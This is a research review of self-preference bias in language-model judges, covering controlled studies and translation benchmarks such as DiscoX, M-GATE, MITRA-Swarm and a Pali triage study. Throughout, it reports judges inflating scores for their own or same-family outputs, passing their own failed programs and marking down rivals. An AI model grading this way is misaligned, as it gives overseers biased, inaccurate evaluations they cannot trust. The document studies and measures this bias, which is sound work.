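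| Judge | Own output really better | Picks its own when it is better | Picks its own when it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| B | 60 | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 |
| C | 0 | – | 80 of 100 |
| D | 80 | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 |

Judge A's preference for its own output is wholly deserved, judge B's is partly deserved and judge C's is undeserved. Judge D picks its own output exactly as often as it should, so the totals show no bias, but it picks its own output ten times when the other was better and the other ten times when its own was better.

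Recent studies therefore focus on cases where the judge's own output is worse. Even if a judge often chooses its own output in these cases, that doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge that can't tell which output is better and picks at random will choose its own half the time, as judges B and D do.

Real quality explains much of models' preference for their own output. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues on tasks with checkable answers. When strong judges preferred their own answers on these tasks, those answers were usually correct.

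Another approach is to compare how different judges rank the same text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered 620 questions from doctors and ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. The answer's quality can't explain this gap, because the judges all ranked the same text, but differences in their standards could. For example, a model that favours short medical answers will write short answers and rank short answers highly, including those from other models.

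### Adjusting for human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings to estimate what each output deserved. For each judge, they fit the equation

judge's score = a + b × human score + s + f

Here, a is the judge's general leniency and b is how closely its scores follow human ones. The self-bias s applies only to the judge's own outputs, and the family bias f applies only to outputs by other models from the same family. The full version also allows for differences between rating criteria.

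Their illustration sets b to 0.8 and s to 0.25 and leaves out a and f. If people rate one output from each model at 0.5, the judge scores the rival's output 0.40 and its own 0.65. If people rate the judge's outputs 0.3 on average and the rival's 0.6, the judge's average scores are 0.49 for itself and 0.48 for the rival, so it looks fair although its bias is still 0.25. If the human averages are 0.8 and 0.5 instead, the judge's averages are 0.89 and 0.40, and the gap of 0.49 is almost twice the real bias.

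Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the method to nine models, which answered questions and summarised texts in response to 596 prompts. Three trained people rated every output. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs higher than the human ratings justified. Llama 3 8B scored its own lower, mainly because it judged them unfaithful to the source. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families.

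These effects were small. Most average scores fell between 0.9 and 1, and the self-bias of the leading models was around 0.02. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so self-bias could determine which of them came first.

The method depends on good human ratings. Agreement among the three raters averaged 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same score on most outputs. If the ratings don't reflect a real difference in quality, that difference can appear as favouritism in the equation's result.

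### Replacing the judge's failure with another model's

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests how much apparent self-preference is just poor judgement. It takes a comparison in which the judge's own output is worse than a rival's, then replaces the judge's output with one from another model that is also worse than the rival's. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, favouritism can't be the reason it voted for its own output.

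They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. One of the nine datasets consisted of German–English translations from the 2019 WMT competition:

| Judge | Average probability of voting for its own worse translation | Excess over another model's worse translation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.0% | 3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.4% | 3.1 points |
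| Gemma 2 9B | 23.3% | 8.1 points |

Qwen 2.5 7B voted for its own worse translations with an average probability of 31%, but it would have given about 28% to another model's worse translations, so only the remaining three percentage points can reflect a preference for its own work. All three excesses of this kind were statistically significant, so some self-preference remained.

Across all tasks, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. About half the experiments no longer showed a significant effect, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own output. But there were some large exceptions. On multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points and Qwen 2.5 72B by 19.

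The control isn't perfect, because two outputs can both lose to a rival without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues found that the replacements came from models with similar success rates to the judge's, and that stricter matching gave similar results. For translation, a majority vote of three language models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) decided which version was worse, so any mistake that two of them shared could count as correct.

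### Passing one's own failures

A computer program can settle some questions of quality without a judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two task collections that a program can check. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with automatic tests. Twelve models produced answers, then judged whether each answer met each requirement.

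The study measures harmful self-preference, meaning undeserved passes, with a ratio:

ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The measure leaves models from the judge's own family out of the comparison. These are some of the results for LiveCodeBench:

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | All verdicts correct |
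|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 74% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 65% |

The ratio measures a judge's fairness, not its reliability. Gemma 3 12B judged its own output and that of other models almost equally, but it marked about 60% of all failures as passes. GPT-5 was the least fair judge, although it was also the most accurate.

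Some of GPT-5's ratio arises because a strong programmer's mistakes tend to be subtle, which makes them harder for any judge to spot than a weak programmer's. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with just Claude Sonnet 4.5, using only tests that both models' programs had failed, the ratio was 5.5 (95% interval 3.1 to 12.8). That is much lower than 20 but still well above 1, which would mean equal treatment.

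All but one of the judges had a ratio above 1 on IFEval, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked requirements one by one. The Last Translation Benchmark also uses such requirements, and there too they reduced self-bias but did not remove it.

Using a panel of judges partly reduces favouritism. A majority vote of five models from different families, including GPT-5, lowered the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18.

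### Whether more capable judges are fairer

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether better judges are also fairer. They had 20 models each answer 100 everyday prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other.

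Each model then compared its own answer with equally good ones. A choice counted only if the model picked the same answer when the order was reversed. The researchers subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model picked a given answer when two other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer 74.1% of the time, 31 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers, picking its own only 19.3% of the time, 23 points below its baseline of 42.2%.

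In total, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no significant bias.

Yang and colleagues measured each model's judging ability on pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen of the 20 models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those thirteen, six favoured themselves by more than eight points, four favoured others by more than eight points, and three fell in between. Across all 20 models, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.17 between judging ability and self-preference, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. These results don't establish a link in either direction, although the study's abstract suggests that stronger models may be more biased.

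There is more evidence within a single family that bias grows with size. On the exam questions used by Roytburg and colleagues, the excess preference of the Qwen 2.5 models rose steadily from 3 points with 3 billion parameters to 19 points with 72 billion. Larger Llama and Gemma models also showed more self-preference than smaller ones in the same family. However, the largest Qwen model had only 50 wrong answers to favour, compared with 173 for the smallest.

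These findings are compatible. Size may increase self-preference among models that one company trained in much the same way, while differences between companies' training methods may hide that effect in a mixed group. The two studies also measure quality differently. Yang and colleagues used scores from two language models, which had a rank correlation of only 0.66. If both underrated a model's answers, that model would look biased for correctly preferring them.

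Extra reasoning didn't reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced it in some models and increased it in others, and greater reasoning effort didn't make GPT-5 fairer on IFEval. Splitting the decision into parts worked better. Yang and colleagues had the four most biased models choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then count the votes, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%.

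### What happens when a judge is told who wrote something

In most experiments, a judge could favour its own output because of the text's style, its content or a belief about who wrote it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style as a possible cause by having models choose sentences instead of writing them.

Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model chose the 20 most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made them.

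Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than the others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. Chae and colleagues therefore adjusted for each judge's severity and for the quality of each model's selections.

The result depended on two weak judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, whose scores nearly all fell on two neighbouring points of the scale. The average self-preference was 0.18 points and statistically significant with all ten judges, but only 0.003 without those two. Even with all ten, it was not significant when the statistical model allowed self-preference to vary between judges, though that variation was large. The experiment therefore found no consistent self-preference, although some judges may have favoured themselves while others did the opposite.

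In a second experiment, the researchers paired 40 of each judge's own selections with 40 by other models that the judge had scored almost the same. They showed the judge every selection twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false.

Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, while the selection's real source had no detectable effect. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised their scores for "own" and lowered them for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised them for "own", GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other", and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them for both.

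Chae and colleagues repeated the test with full-length research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so the label doesn't make a judge more generous on every criterion.

When a model grades a translation in the same conversation in which it wrote it, the translation is in effect labelled as its own. A neutral description of who wrote the translation might also affect the model's judgement. Marashian and colleagues told their models that "an LLM" had written the translation. If the models took this to mean another system, it may have added to their excessive doubt about correct words.

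Real names had a different effect in the medical study. When the judges saw which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. Some models may not connect their product name with themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT, Gemini and Claude strongly associated their own names with positive words when tested through public chat services. But GPT-4o showed no such preference through the API, where it may not have been able to identify itself.

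### Recognition, familiarity or shared mistakes

Researchers have proposed several causes for the self-preference that remains. Each predicts that a different set of texts will get undeserved credit:

| Explanation | Texts that get extra credit | What should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Texts the judge believes it wrote | Making the judge believe someone else wrote them |
| Familiarity | Texts the judge finds probable, whoever wrote them | Comparing texts that the judge finds equally probable |
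| Shared mistakes | Texts with errors the judge would make itself | Comparing texts with the same errors, or showing the judge the correct answer |

**Recognition.** The best evidence comes from an additional test by Pombal and colleagues. They asked nine open models whether they had written each output, then calculated the self-preference ratio separately for the outputs that a model correctly claimed and those it didn't:

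| Collection | Ratio when the judge recognised its output | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On LiveCodeBench, the judges were too lenient towards programs they recognised as their own, and slightly harsher towards their own programs that they didn't recognise than towards unrelated models' programs. On IFEval, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The LiveCodeBench result fits the correlation between recognition and preference that Panickssery and colleagues found in summaries. But the preference could be causing the recognition. Davidson and colleagues found that models tend to claim whichever text they think is best, so a judge that wrongly believes a program is correct may be more likely to claim it.

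Other results count against recognition as the main cause. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the summarisation task that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 had recognised its own summaries well in the original experiment, so if recognition were the main cause, it should have favoured its own worse summaries over other models' worse ones. Instead, it gave its own a probability 18 points lower on one collection and 23 points lower on the other. GPT-3.5 showed the same reversal. GPT-5, rather than human judges, decided which summaries were worse, but these results still weaken the original case considerably.

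The rubric study's results for models from the same family are also hard to explain by self-recognition. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was even more lenient towards GPT-5's failed programs (a ratio of 8.95) than towards its own (5.97). Self-recognition could explain this only if the judge mistook GPT-5's programs for its own. The subtlety of GPT-5's mistakes may explain part of the difference.

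The label experiment shows that a belief about authorship can change a score, but not that judges form such a belief without a label.

**Familiarity.** A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, meaning that the model assigns it a high probability. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports that Wataoka and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it. If so, self-preference is one case of a general preference for predictable text. This would also explain why judges favour models from their own family, which probably write similarly.

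Pombal and colleagues tested this by sorting outputs into four groups by perplexity. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the self-preference ratio should be close to 1 within each group. In the lowest-perplexity group, it was close to 1 on IFEval (0.94) and HealthBench (1.03), but 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. The test is fairly coarse, because a judge's own programs could still be more familiar to it than the others in the same group. The remaining groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

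Chae and colleagues argue that their first experiment also counts against familiarity, because a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it but got no consistent advantage. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the ten models had written the sentences and the study didn't measure the probability each judge assigned to them. A model may have clear habits in choosing story elements even if the resulting list is no easier for it to predict. The label result is harder to reconcile with familiarity, because the selection stayed the same and only the stated author changed. But familiarity could still matter when there are no labels.

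A judge may accept an error because it would make the same one, a shared blind spot that Zouhar and colleagues proposed for translation. This would explain why a judge is lenient towards bad answers in general, so it fits the study by Roytburg and colleagues, in which 90% of measured self-preference disappeared. But a judge that guesses on hard questions would produce the same result, and the study's control doesn't separate the two explanations.

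Pombal and colleagues found more direct evidence that judges make the same errors. They looked at requirements that all twelve models had failed, so every "pass" verdict was a mistake. If the judges erred independently, their agreement would be about 0 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. These shared errors also help explain why a panel vote doesn't remove all the bias.

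A mistake that only the judge makes would look more like favouritism than a shared one, because the judge would repeat it when grading and approve its own wrong answer but not other models' different ones. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also ran their control using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise. So the remaining preference can't come entirely from the judge's belief in its wrong answer, and something about its own version must also matter.

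The German–English data are the only direct evidence on translation in these experiments. Most of the apparent self-preference in those data was a willingness to vote for a worse translation regardless of who wrote it. Repeated misreadings are more likely in a language like Bemba, so replacing a judge's translation with another model's might remove less of the bias there. Testing this would require replacements that contain the same misreading.

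## Translation projects that checked their own AI judges

Replacing a judge's output with another model's, or having people rate every text, takes more work than most translation projects can do. Four projects ran simpler checks on their LLM judges. *DiscoX* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three possible judges with human experts. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) used a panel of three judges and measured how much each one favoured its own company's models. *MITRA-Swarm* (Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used separate judges to steer its Sanskrit translation system and to produce the published scores. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tested whether automatic scores pick out the translations that a person should check. The texts were in Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures.

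| Project | Judge | What it graded | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoX | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with o3 and DeepSeek-R1 for comparison | Long specialist texts, Chinese to English and the reverse | Experts' scores for four systems | o3 ranked itself first, experts ranked it third; Gemini showed no clear bias |
| M-GATE | GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | English sentences translated into 29 languages and back | Each judge against the other two; three linguists on 300 items | A judge favoured its own model by 0.035 points on a scale from 1 to 5 |
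| MITRA-Swarm | Gemma 4 inside the system, GPT-4o mini outside it | English translations of 1,000 Sanskrit verses | One judge against the other | Gemma's scores were 1.9 to 6.8 points higher, out of 100 |
| Metzger | Two panels, with three models scoring each translation | 3,000 English translations of Pali passages | 500 translations labelled by the author | 43 of the 50 that the stronger panel rated worst had major errors |

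### One judge against human experts

The DiscoX benchmark has 200 texts, including scientific papers, news and literature, that average about 1,700 tokens. Its judge first checks that the output is a translation, then looks for errors of accuracy, fluency and style in separate passes. For accuracy, it also uses checkpoints written by experts, which resemble the verification rules in the Last Translation Benchmark. A further step removes duplicates, so that a translation doesn't lose points for the same omission under three headings. The translation loses between 2 and 50 points out of 100 for each remaining error.

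Zhao and colleagues tried three models in this role. All three were also among the four systems whose translations they graded (a judge's score for itself is in bold):

| Translations by | Experts | o3 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.35 | 74.96 | **69.66** | 64.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.45 | 71.10 | 67.90 | 64.86 |
| o3 | 51.70 | **77.54** | 62.96 | 62.50 |
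| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.25 | 72.78 | 67.82 | **63.04** |

All three judges scored the translations higher than the experts did, but OpenAI's o3 scored its own 26 points higher and other systems' only 14 to 22 points higher. The most informative comparison is with DeepSeek-R1, whose translations the experts scored almost the same as o3's. o3 scored its own translations nearly five points above DeepSeek-R1's, while the other two judges scored DeepSeek-R1's higher.

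*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, uses a formula that removes both a judge's general leniency and the real quality of its work:

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − its average score for others) − (the same gap according to other judges)

With the experts in place of the other judges, the result for o3 is

(77.54 − 72.95) − (51.70 − 56.68) = 4.59 + 4.98 ≈ 9.6

The same calculation gives 4.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and −4.5 for Gemini. These two smaller figures may not reflect any preference, because all three judges tended to add more points to the translations the experts liked least. This raises DeepSeek-R1's figure and lowers Gemini's.

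Zhao and colleagues conclude that Gemini shows no self-preference. Its rank alone couldn't prove this, because the experts also put Gemini first, so inflating its own score wouldn't have changed its position. But Gemini added fewer points to its own translations than to anyone else's, and on the full benchmark it scored GPT-5 above itself, 76.66 to 71.25. In *AlienBench* (2026), which doesn't involve translation, removing the judge from a model's own company never lowered that model's rank, but this test also can't detect score changes too small to alter the order.

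A judge's overall agreement with experts can also hide favouritism. Averaged over comparisons of systems and of single translations, o3 agreed with the experts 58.2% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 57.8%. A developer who looked only at those figures would have thought the two judges about equally good.

The check's results also apply only to the judges it tested. In December 2025, Zhao and colleagues published new results with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. It gave itself the highest score, 75.83, followed by GPT-5.1 with 75.06, and they report no test of whether it favours itself.

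### A mixed panel that reads only English

A judge that grades a translation into Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, needs to know Dzongkha. Burkert and colleagues avoid this requirement by having each model translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and then, in separate requests, translate the results back. The judges compare the returned English with the original and score how much of the meaning survived, from 1 to 5. In one example, the speaker denies calling someone a liar but points out that his figures don't match the documents. The returned version, "I'm not saying he lied; the figures just don't match", scores 3 because it loses the veiled accusation.

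To measure favouritism, the researchers compared each judge's score with the average of the other two for the same text. Judges favoured their own exact model by 0.035 points (95% interval 0.014 to 0.056) and models from their own company by 0.025. The final score is the average of three judges, so a bias of 0.035 in one judge adds only about 0.012 points to it, or 0.003 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the models ranged from 0.40 to 0.82 for the harder half of the sentences.

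Grading English could reduce bias in two ways. The judge never reads the foreign text, so it can't repeat a misreading of it, which may have caused the self-bias in translations from Bemba. The judge also doesn't have to assess the quality of foreign text, which models can do poorly. In Burkert and colleagues' grammar test, which used sentences that linguists wrote to fool language models, the best model's verdicts had a Matthews correlation of only 0.36 with the right answers, and models mostly erred by accepting bad sentences.

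The task also depends little on a judge's taste. Most of the sentences are short, the prompt includes an instruction to ignore differences in wording, and for nearly all the sentences it also includes the meaning that the translation must preserve. But nobody had the same judges grade the foreign translations for comparison, so the small effect could have another cause, such as the choice of judges.

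The method has a serious weakness because the same model translates in both directions. Suppose a model again uses the feminine *sestry* for the two nurses with the men's record. It would probably translate *sestry* back as "nurses", and the judges would see a perfect match. Even a fair judge can't catch the mistake, because it doesn't appear in the back-translation.

The human check has the same limit, because the three linguists who scored 300 of the sentences translated back into English didn't see the foreign versions. Their average scores correlated at 0.78 with the panel's, and the panel was 0.21 points stricter, so it didn't inflate the models' scores. This supports using the panel to compare English with English, but it doesn't show that the Czech or Dzongkha translations were correct.

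Agreement within the panel is weaker evidence. The judges' scores correlated at 0.83 with one another but only at about 0.65 with those of individual linguists. Part of the difference arises because linguists' scores correlated at only 0.71 with one another, but mistakes shared by all three judges could explain some of it.

Using a panel of judges from different companies reduces favouritism but doesn't remove it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested judges from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and found that all four supported their own family's answers more than the other judges did. If every judge on a panel does this, the bonuses partly cancel out between companies that have a judge, but companies without one get no bonus. Ten of the 13 companies in M-GATE have no judge on the panel. Their disadvantage is only about a hundredth of a point, but such a disadvantage could matter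 on a panel with stronger biases.

In K-Bench, two of the three judges were also contestants, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the only judge to rank itself first. It did so by scoring Claude Opus 5 at 6.40, while the other two judges gave Claude 8.15 and 8.29. A judge can therefore favour itself by marking down a rival, and checking only the scores it gives itself would miss this. K-Bench recommends leaving contestants off the panel or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them.

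### A separate judge for the published scores

MITRA-Swarm translates classical Sanskrit verse with two models from Google's Gemma family. Sanskrit poets often leave out subjects and objects, so one step restores these from the surrounding verses. A Gemma 4 model scores the drafts, and the system criticises and revises any that score below 80. GPT-4o mini, which does not help produce the translations, then scores the finished ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues publish only GPT-4o mini's scores.

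They tested 12 versions of the system, and the internal judge gave higher scores than GPT-4o mini for all of them. Here are four of the versions, with Gemma's score worked out by adding the published gap to GPT-4o mini's score:

| Version | GPT-4o mini's score | Gap | Gemma's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single translation | 85.27 | 2.84 | 88.11 |
| Translation revised by general self-criticism | 85.39 | 5.65 | 91.04 |
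| Full system | 85.90 | 5.43 | 91.33 |
| Best of five translations | 85.58 | 6.79 | 92.37 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the whole gap to self-preference, but their data can't show this because Gemma may just be a more lenient judge than GPT-4o mini. Separating the two explanations would require both judges to also score translations by an unrelated model, and every translation in the experiment came from the Gemma family.

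Suppose Gemma gave its own family's translations 88 and an unrelated model's 86, while GPT-4o mini gave the same translations 85 and 83 (the numbers are invented). Both judges' scores differ by two points, so the K-Bench formula gives a self-preference of 0, and Gemma is just three points more lenient with both. If Gemma gave the unrelated model's translations 83 instead, its self-preference would be (88 − 83) − (85 − 83) = 3.

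The unrelated translations should also be of similar quality, because a judge's leniency can vary with quality, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's did in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, uses human labels to account for differences in quality. It measures how much a judge overrates a related model relative to those labels, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. Most pairs of a judge and a related model showed some favouritism after this subtraction.

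The gap is also more than twice as large for the best of five translations as for a single one. Selection is a likelier cause of this difference than constant leniency or a constant preference for Gemma's work, neither of which explains it. Suppose five drafts all deserve 85, and a fair but imprecise judge scores them 80, 83, 85, 87 and 90. Its scores are right on average, but it picks the last draft and reports 90, which is five points too high.

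This selection inflation fits the figures well. Choosing the best of five drafts raised Gemma's score by 4.3 points, but GPT-4o mini's by only 0.3. The largest of five random errors averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the drafts were equally good, random errors with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points would be enough to widen the gap by the four points observed. The drafts for this version also came from a more random setting, which may have had some effect.

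Selecting among drafts can also amplify the effect of self-preference. If Gemma rates certain phrasings highly, choosing the draft it rates highest will tend to pick the one with the most of them. Revision can have a similar effect, as happened when GPT-4 revised its own translations over ten rounds. In MITRA-Swarm, general self-criticism raised Gemma's score by 2.9 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.1.

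So the gap of about 2.8 points for single translations could come from leniency, self-preference or both. Most of the increase for the best of five probably comes from selection.

Whatever the cause, using a separate judge was worthwhile. The full system beat a single translation by 3.2 points on Gemma's scores, five times the 0.63 points on GPT-4o mini's. Gemma's scores would also have ranked the best of five first among all 12 versions, whereas GPT-4o mini scored it below the full system, though that difference could be due to chance. The full system also beat a single translation when both were compared with human translations by the character and word sequences they shared.

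A separate judge prevents selection inflation only if it has no part in choosing the translations. It can still make its own mistakes or share the first judge's. GPT-4o mini comes from a different company, but Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. Bhardwaj and colleagues had no human ratings that could reveal such errors.

### Recalculating the score from the listed errors

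Both judges in MITRA-Swarm were instructed to list the errors in a translation and then calculate a score, starting from 100 and subtracting 25 points for each critical error, 5 for each major one and 1 for each minor one. GPT-4o mini's score differed from the one its own error list implied 96.4% of the time, and the average difference was 16.4 points. For example, it might list one major error and two minor ones, which should give 93, but report a score of 80.

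The researchers ignored the stated totals and did the subtraction themselves. The 12 versions scored between 85.2 and 85.9, so arithmetic mistakes of 16 points could easily have hidden the differences between them. Adding three worked examples to the prompt helped only partly. On a smaller sample, the judge's total still differed from its list 79.3% of the time, by an average of 8.5 points.

Recalculating makes a score consistent with the list of errors, but the list can still be wrong. A translation with *sestry* gets a perfect 100 if the judge misses the word, and labelling a major error as critical deducts 20 extra points. Scores for the same translations with and without the worked examples had a correlation of only 0.47, so the lists may also depend on the wording of the prompt.

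DiscoX also calculates its scores from listed errors. Removing duplicate errors seems to help its judge a little, since the judge's agreement with experts about which system was better fell from 85% to 80% without that step.

### Ranking systems and trusting a single translation

The 85% figure is for whole systems. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of two translations of the same text was better, it agreed with the experts only about 56% of the time. Some pairs are ties, so guessing would probably score below 50%, but 56% is still far too low for anyone relying on the translation of a particular contract or medical paper.

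M-GATE shows a similar difference. For a single returned sentence, the panel's average score differed from the linguists' by 0.69 points on average. That could turn a 4 (minor loss of detail) into nearly a 3 (substantial loss). A model's overall result averages up to 2,900 sentences, so many of these errors cancel out.

Metzger's study is about single translations. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3 each translated 15,493 Pali passages, far more than an expert could check. Two panels of models then scored a sample of 3,000 translations from 0 to 100, using a prompt based on the version of Kocmi and Federmann's prompt that doesn't need a reference translation. The stronger panel was GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other was the three translators and Kimi K2.6, and no model scored its own work.

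The three models in the stronger panel also labelled all 3,000 translations as valid or as containing a minor or major error, this time with an existing English translation to help them. Testing the panel's scores against those labels is partly circular, because the same models produced both. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore labelled 500 of the translations himself and found major errors in 91:

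| Panel | AUC, models' labels | AUC, Metzger's labels | Major errors among the worst 50 | Major errors among the worst 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | 0.970 | 0.924 | 43 | 67 |
| Translators' peers | 0.885 | 0.789 | 33 | 51 |

Here AUC measures how well the scores separate major errors from everything else. The stronger panel did somewhat worse against Metzger's labels than against the models' labels, which had probably made it look better than it was. But it still did well. Of the 100 translations it scored lowest, 97 contained at least a minor error, so nearly all were worth an expert's time.

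Another pair of figures makes the drop look larger than it is. Checking the worst-scoring 10% of translations caught 81.6% of the major errors according to the models' labels, but only 47.3% according to Metzger's. Metzger labelled 91 major errors in the set of 500, where the worst 10% is 50 translations, so even perfect scoring could have caught only 55% of them. The models labelled 207 major errors in the set of 3,000, all of which could have fitted into the worst 300.

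The scores are much less useful for showing that a translation is safe. Metzger also tried a rule that flags a translation if any of the three stronger models scores it 60 or lower. It flagged 111 of the 500 translations and caught 69 of the 91 major errors. The other 22 scored above 60 with all three models, which shows that three strong judges from different companies can all miss a major error. Metzger deliberately included many cases where the scores and labels disagreed, so these figures don't estimate how often major errors would be missed in ordinary use.

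The models caught 85 of the 91 major errors Metzger labelled, but they also marked as errors 102 of the 310 translations he considered valid. A project that used the models' labels as its standard would have overestimated how many of its translations were wrong. Metzger's labels have limits too, since he was the only human rater and what counts as an error in a religious text is partly a matter of interpretation.

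The peer panel did worse even though no model scored its own translations. Excluding self-scoring prevents direct favouritism, but it doesn't make a judge better at Pali or remove errors that similar models share. The comparison isn't entirely neutral, because Metzger chose 450 of the 500 translations partly by the stronger panel's scores, but the peer panel also did clearly worse on the full sample of 3,000. A model scoring its own translations would probably judge them no better than its peers, though Metzger didn't test this.

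He also tried translating the English back into Pali and comparing the result with the original. This gave an AUC of 0.824 against the models' labels, well below the stronger panel's 0.970. He compared shared character sequences, whereas M-GATE compares meaning, so the result doesn't show how well M-GATE's method would find individual errors.

Metzger's best results depended on judges that he considered stronger than the translators. A project that already translates with the strongest model available has no stronger judge to use, and he points out that it should expect results closer to those of the peer panel.
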